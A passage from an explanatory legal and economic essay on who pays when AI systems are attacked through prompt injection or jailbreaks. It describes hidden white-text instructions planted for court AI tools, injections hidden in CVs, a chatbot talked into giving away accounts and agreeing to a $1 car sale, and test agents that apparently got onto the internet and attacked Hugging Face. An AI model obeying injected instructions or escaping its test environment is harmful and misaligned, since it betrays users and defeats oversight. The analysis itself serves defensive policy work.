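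In the other case, 19-year-old Gareth Crosskey persuaded Facebook's staff to give him the password to someone else's account. He pleaded guilty, and the appeal court reduced his sentence to eight months. The people who took over Instagram accounts in 2026 used much the same method on Meta's chatbot. In Britain, they would probably be guilty once they had entered an account, regardless of how a court judged their conversation with the chatbot.

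Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that impair the reliability of data, and carries up to ten years in prison. The High Court has applied it to a false record of who had sent some information. A hidden instruction that plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory might also qualify, if prosecutors could prove that the business behind it knew it had no permission. The Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, so sending a false invoice to an AI agent can be fraud even if no human reads it.

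### What punishment adds to the attacker's bill

There seems to be no reported prosecution for a language attack under either computer-misuse law. The known penalties come from judges protecting their own courts. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found an instruction in a petition, written in white text on a white background, for the court's AI tool to respond to the petition only superficially. The tool detected and blocked the text. According to Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, the court fined the two lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), 10% of the value of the case, and referred them for professional discipline.

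In August, a Connecticut judge reading a file on paper noticed odd white space and found similar instructions from Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself. Elliott lost the right to file documents electronically and now has to deliver them in person. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe this as apparently the first American decision to penalise such an attack on a court.

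These penalties may be too small to deter anyone who expects the trick to work. If courts caught half of all such attempts, a fine of 10% of the claim would cost 5% of the claim on average, so hidden text that raised the chance of winning by more than about five percentage points would still be profitable. Lawyers have more to fear from losing their licence, but that threat doesn't apply to someone like Elliott.

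Outside court, the risk is smaller still. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real CVs, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. Over 90% of these injections listed invented skills or work history and gave the AI system no instructions. Most of those roughly 2,000 applicants probably faced nothing worse than rejection.

Even a tiny chance of punishment could matter, because an attacker with a low success rate runs that risk many times for each success. In the invented example near the start, the language attacker succeeded 1% of the time and needed at least $5 from each success. Suppose each attempt also carried a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000 to a fine or seizure. That would add an average of $0.50 to the cost of each attempt and raise the minimum needed from each success to $55. The British act covers attackers abroad when the target computer is in Britain, but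 police would still have to identify whoever wrote the text on a web page.

Civil claims don't fill the gap. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) generally requires at least $5,000 of loss, which can include the cost of investigating the attack. A person whose agent gives away $300 therefore usually can't sue under the act on their own, though a company can. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused a competitor of using prompts to extract its confidential instructions. The competitor replied that the instructions couldn't be secret if anyone could get them by asking. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim and relied on unauthorised access and other grounds instead. The case was on hold for mediation when Bush and Gray described it in July.

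### The company that deploys the system

The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a chatbot's mistake rather than an attack. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly said that customers could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

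Later courts have also declined to treat software as a separate wrongdoer. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement that Grok posted about a campaign group. The Ninth Circuit likewise described Perplexity's assistant as a tool, although in that case the description protected the company. Neither case involved a deceived AI system, and no reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to have decided whether a deployer must pay when an outsider hijacks its agent.

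Whether a company has to pay will probably depend on whether the person claiming the money tricked the AI system or was harmed by the trick. In 2023, a man talked a California car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Chevrolet for $1. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and a court would probably have sided with the dealer, because someone who knows that an offer is a mistake generally can't enforce it. A customer whose account was given to a stranger by a company's support bot has a stronger claim, because the customer did nothing wrong and, under *Moffatt*, the company couldn't blame the bot. The company could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and that a criminal caused the loss.

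Khanna proposes a duty for deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect injection. He cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to guard against SQL injection. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because Guess could have fixed its flaw, whereas a court can't reasonably order a deployer to make its model impossible to mislead.

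A court can ask whether the deployer limited what a hijacked agent could do, as Bush and Gray advise. Such limits often pass Hand's test easily. By the earlier estimate, having an employee approve an agent's riskiest actions costs about $700 a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least a fifth of a $3,500 expected loss.

A deployer can't rely on the defense that its competitors take no more care. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them at the time. Giving AI agents too many permissions could likewise be negligent even if the whole industry does it.

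Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists at least five overlapping sets of European regulations that can impose duties on companies providing or deploying agents. These rules don't necessarily compensate people who are harmed. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, worked with the law firm AWO on four realistic cases of harm from AI assistants and had difficulty finding an effective legal route to redress in any of them.

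### The company that makes the model

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took care. Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A company that builds a product on another developer's model can be liable as the product's manufacturer, and that developer can be liable for supplying a defective component.

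Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability.

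This could make a developer pay for the whole harm from a prompt injection, but only if the product was defective. A developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance, since no model has it. A claimant could point to a safer competitor, or to a missing limit on what the agent could do. The directive excuses manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge available at the time. That defence is little help here, because prompt injection, though hard to fix, has been publicly known since 2022.

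Most of the losses so far would fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't repay someone whose agent sent money to a thief, and companies can't claim under it. If an attacker's message made a household robot injure someone, or made an assistant delete a family's photographs, the victims would have a much better case.

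American law has no single equivalent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims. Both cases are about harm to users and involve no attacker.

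In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which in effect means that OpenAI could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

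The court has not yet ruled, and this was not a language attack, since nobody talked those agents into it. But the foreseeability argument would also apply to language attacks. OpenAI has published the success rates of known injections against its models, and a victim's lawyer could cite them as proof that the company expected some attacks to work. If courts treat such figures mainly as admissions, developers will have a reason to publish fewer of them, and deployers will find it harder to choose a safe model. A court could avoid this by giving developers credit for warning their customers.

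A developer's contract with its customers often decides in advance who bears the loss. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's consumer terms from late 2024 set the limit at that amount or $100, whichever was greater. If a company pays $12,000 a year for a model and an attacker hijacks its agent and causes a $175,000 loss, a twelve-month limit leaves the company to bear at least $163,000.

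A limit like this can be reasonable between two businesses if the customer controls what the agent may do and gets a lower price for taking on the risk. It works badly when the customer can't judge the risk. It also can't bind people outside the contract, such as a person whose data the agent leaks. The European directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to escape what they owe injured people.

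### When a deceived agent pays a thief

When money is stolen, payment law may matter more than any of this, because it determines whether a bank has to refund the loss. Most of its rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. This is hard to decide when an attacker has hijacked an AI agent, because the customer allowed the agent to make payments, but not to pay a thief.

| Type of payment | Usual rule | If an attacker deceives an agent |
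|---|---|---|
| US consumer's bank transfer | The bank refunds most of an unauthorised payment | The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access |
| US company's bank transfer | The company bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure | The company probably bears it |
| US credit card | The customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use | Unclear, but the customer may get a refund if goods never arrive |
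| UK consumer's bank transfer | Banks refund people whom criminals deceive into paying, up to £85,000 | Unclear, because the rule assumes that the criminal deceived a person |
| Cryptocurrency | No general right to a refund | The owner bears it |

American consumers have strong protection when a thief steals their bank details. The protection is weaker when they gave somebody access and that person misused it, because the law generally treats such payments as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when the customer gave access to an AI agent. The customer could reply that the order came from the attacker, who never had any authority. The card networks Visa and Mastercard promise customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, which raises the same question of whether the agent's payment was authorised.

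Better records would help settle who pays. In September 2025, Google announced a payment protocol in which a customer digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy. If the agent then pays for something else, the customer can show that it exceeded its instructions. The signature doesn't help if an attacker persuades the agent to buy a worthless item that fits the signed description.

Since October 2024, British law has required banks to refund most consumers who were deceived into making a domestic bank transfer, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Charging the receiving bank makes economic sense because thieves depend on money mules' accounts to withdraw the money, and that bank is best placed to notice them.

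The rule clearly helped victims. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, banks returned about 86% of the eligible money in the first three months, compared with roughly two-thirds of losses in 2023 under a mostly voluntary system. Whether the rule prevented fraud is less clear. The trade body UK Finance counted 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. Banks may have stopped many small frauds while criminals concentrated on larger ones, or moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Other measures began at about the same time, including a power for banks to delay suspicious payments, so the figures can't isolate the effect of liability.

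### Developer, deployer or both?

The argument for making developers pay is that one developer can reduce the losses of many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model and each has an expected loss of $500 a year from attacks, or $5 million in total. Training that costs $1 million and halves the risk would save $2.5 million. No customer would pay more than $250 for it, and none could retrain the model. If the developer is liable for the losses, it has a reason to do the training.

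A developer doesn't know whether a customer's agent will summarise recipes or pay invoices. If the developer had to pay for every misuse, it would design against the most dangerous one, and all its customers would face the resulting restrictions. Biologists have already faced such restrictions with Claude Fable 5.

Deployers know what their agents do and choose their permissions, and a limit on payments works however an attacker words a message. So they can prevent most thefts more cheaply than anyone else. But many deployers are small, and a shop with $50,000 in assets can't pay more than that, so the threat of a $1 million judgment gives it no more reason to take care than the threat of a $50,000 one. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers checked the agent's permissions before selling a policy.

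Splitting a loss evenly between the developer and the deployer can leave both with too little reason to prevent it. Suppose each could take a precaution that costs $30,000 and prevents $40,000 of expected loss. Both precautions are worth taking, but if each side pays half of any loss, each saves only $20,000 by spending $30,000, so neither takes its precaution. The British rule has the same weakness, since each bank pays for its own precautions and gets only half the benefit.

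Courts can avoid this by asking what each party should have done. If only one was careless, such as a deployer that skipped a cheap limit on payments, that party pays for all the harm. If both the deployer and the developer were careless, the victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost between them. The European directive treats several liable companies this way. This approach costs more than a fixed split because someone has to reconstruct what happened, and records of what agents did are often poor. A court could encourage better records by presuming that a company that kept none was careless.

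When an attacker hijacks an agent to steal money, the evidence on costs favours assigning liability to the deployer first, because it can cap payments for far less than a developer would spend trying to make the model impossible to fool. When a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the deployer often can't prevent the harm by removing one of the model's permissions, and usually only the developer can make the attack more expensive. In either case, a negligence rule leaves the victim with the loss if both companies took every precaution worth its cost.
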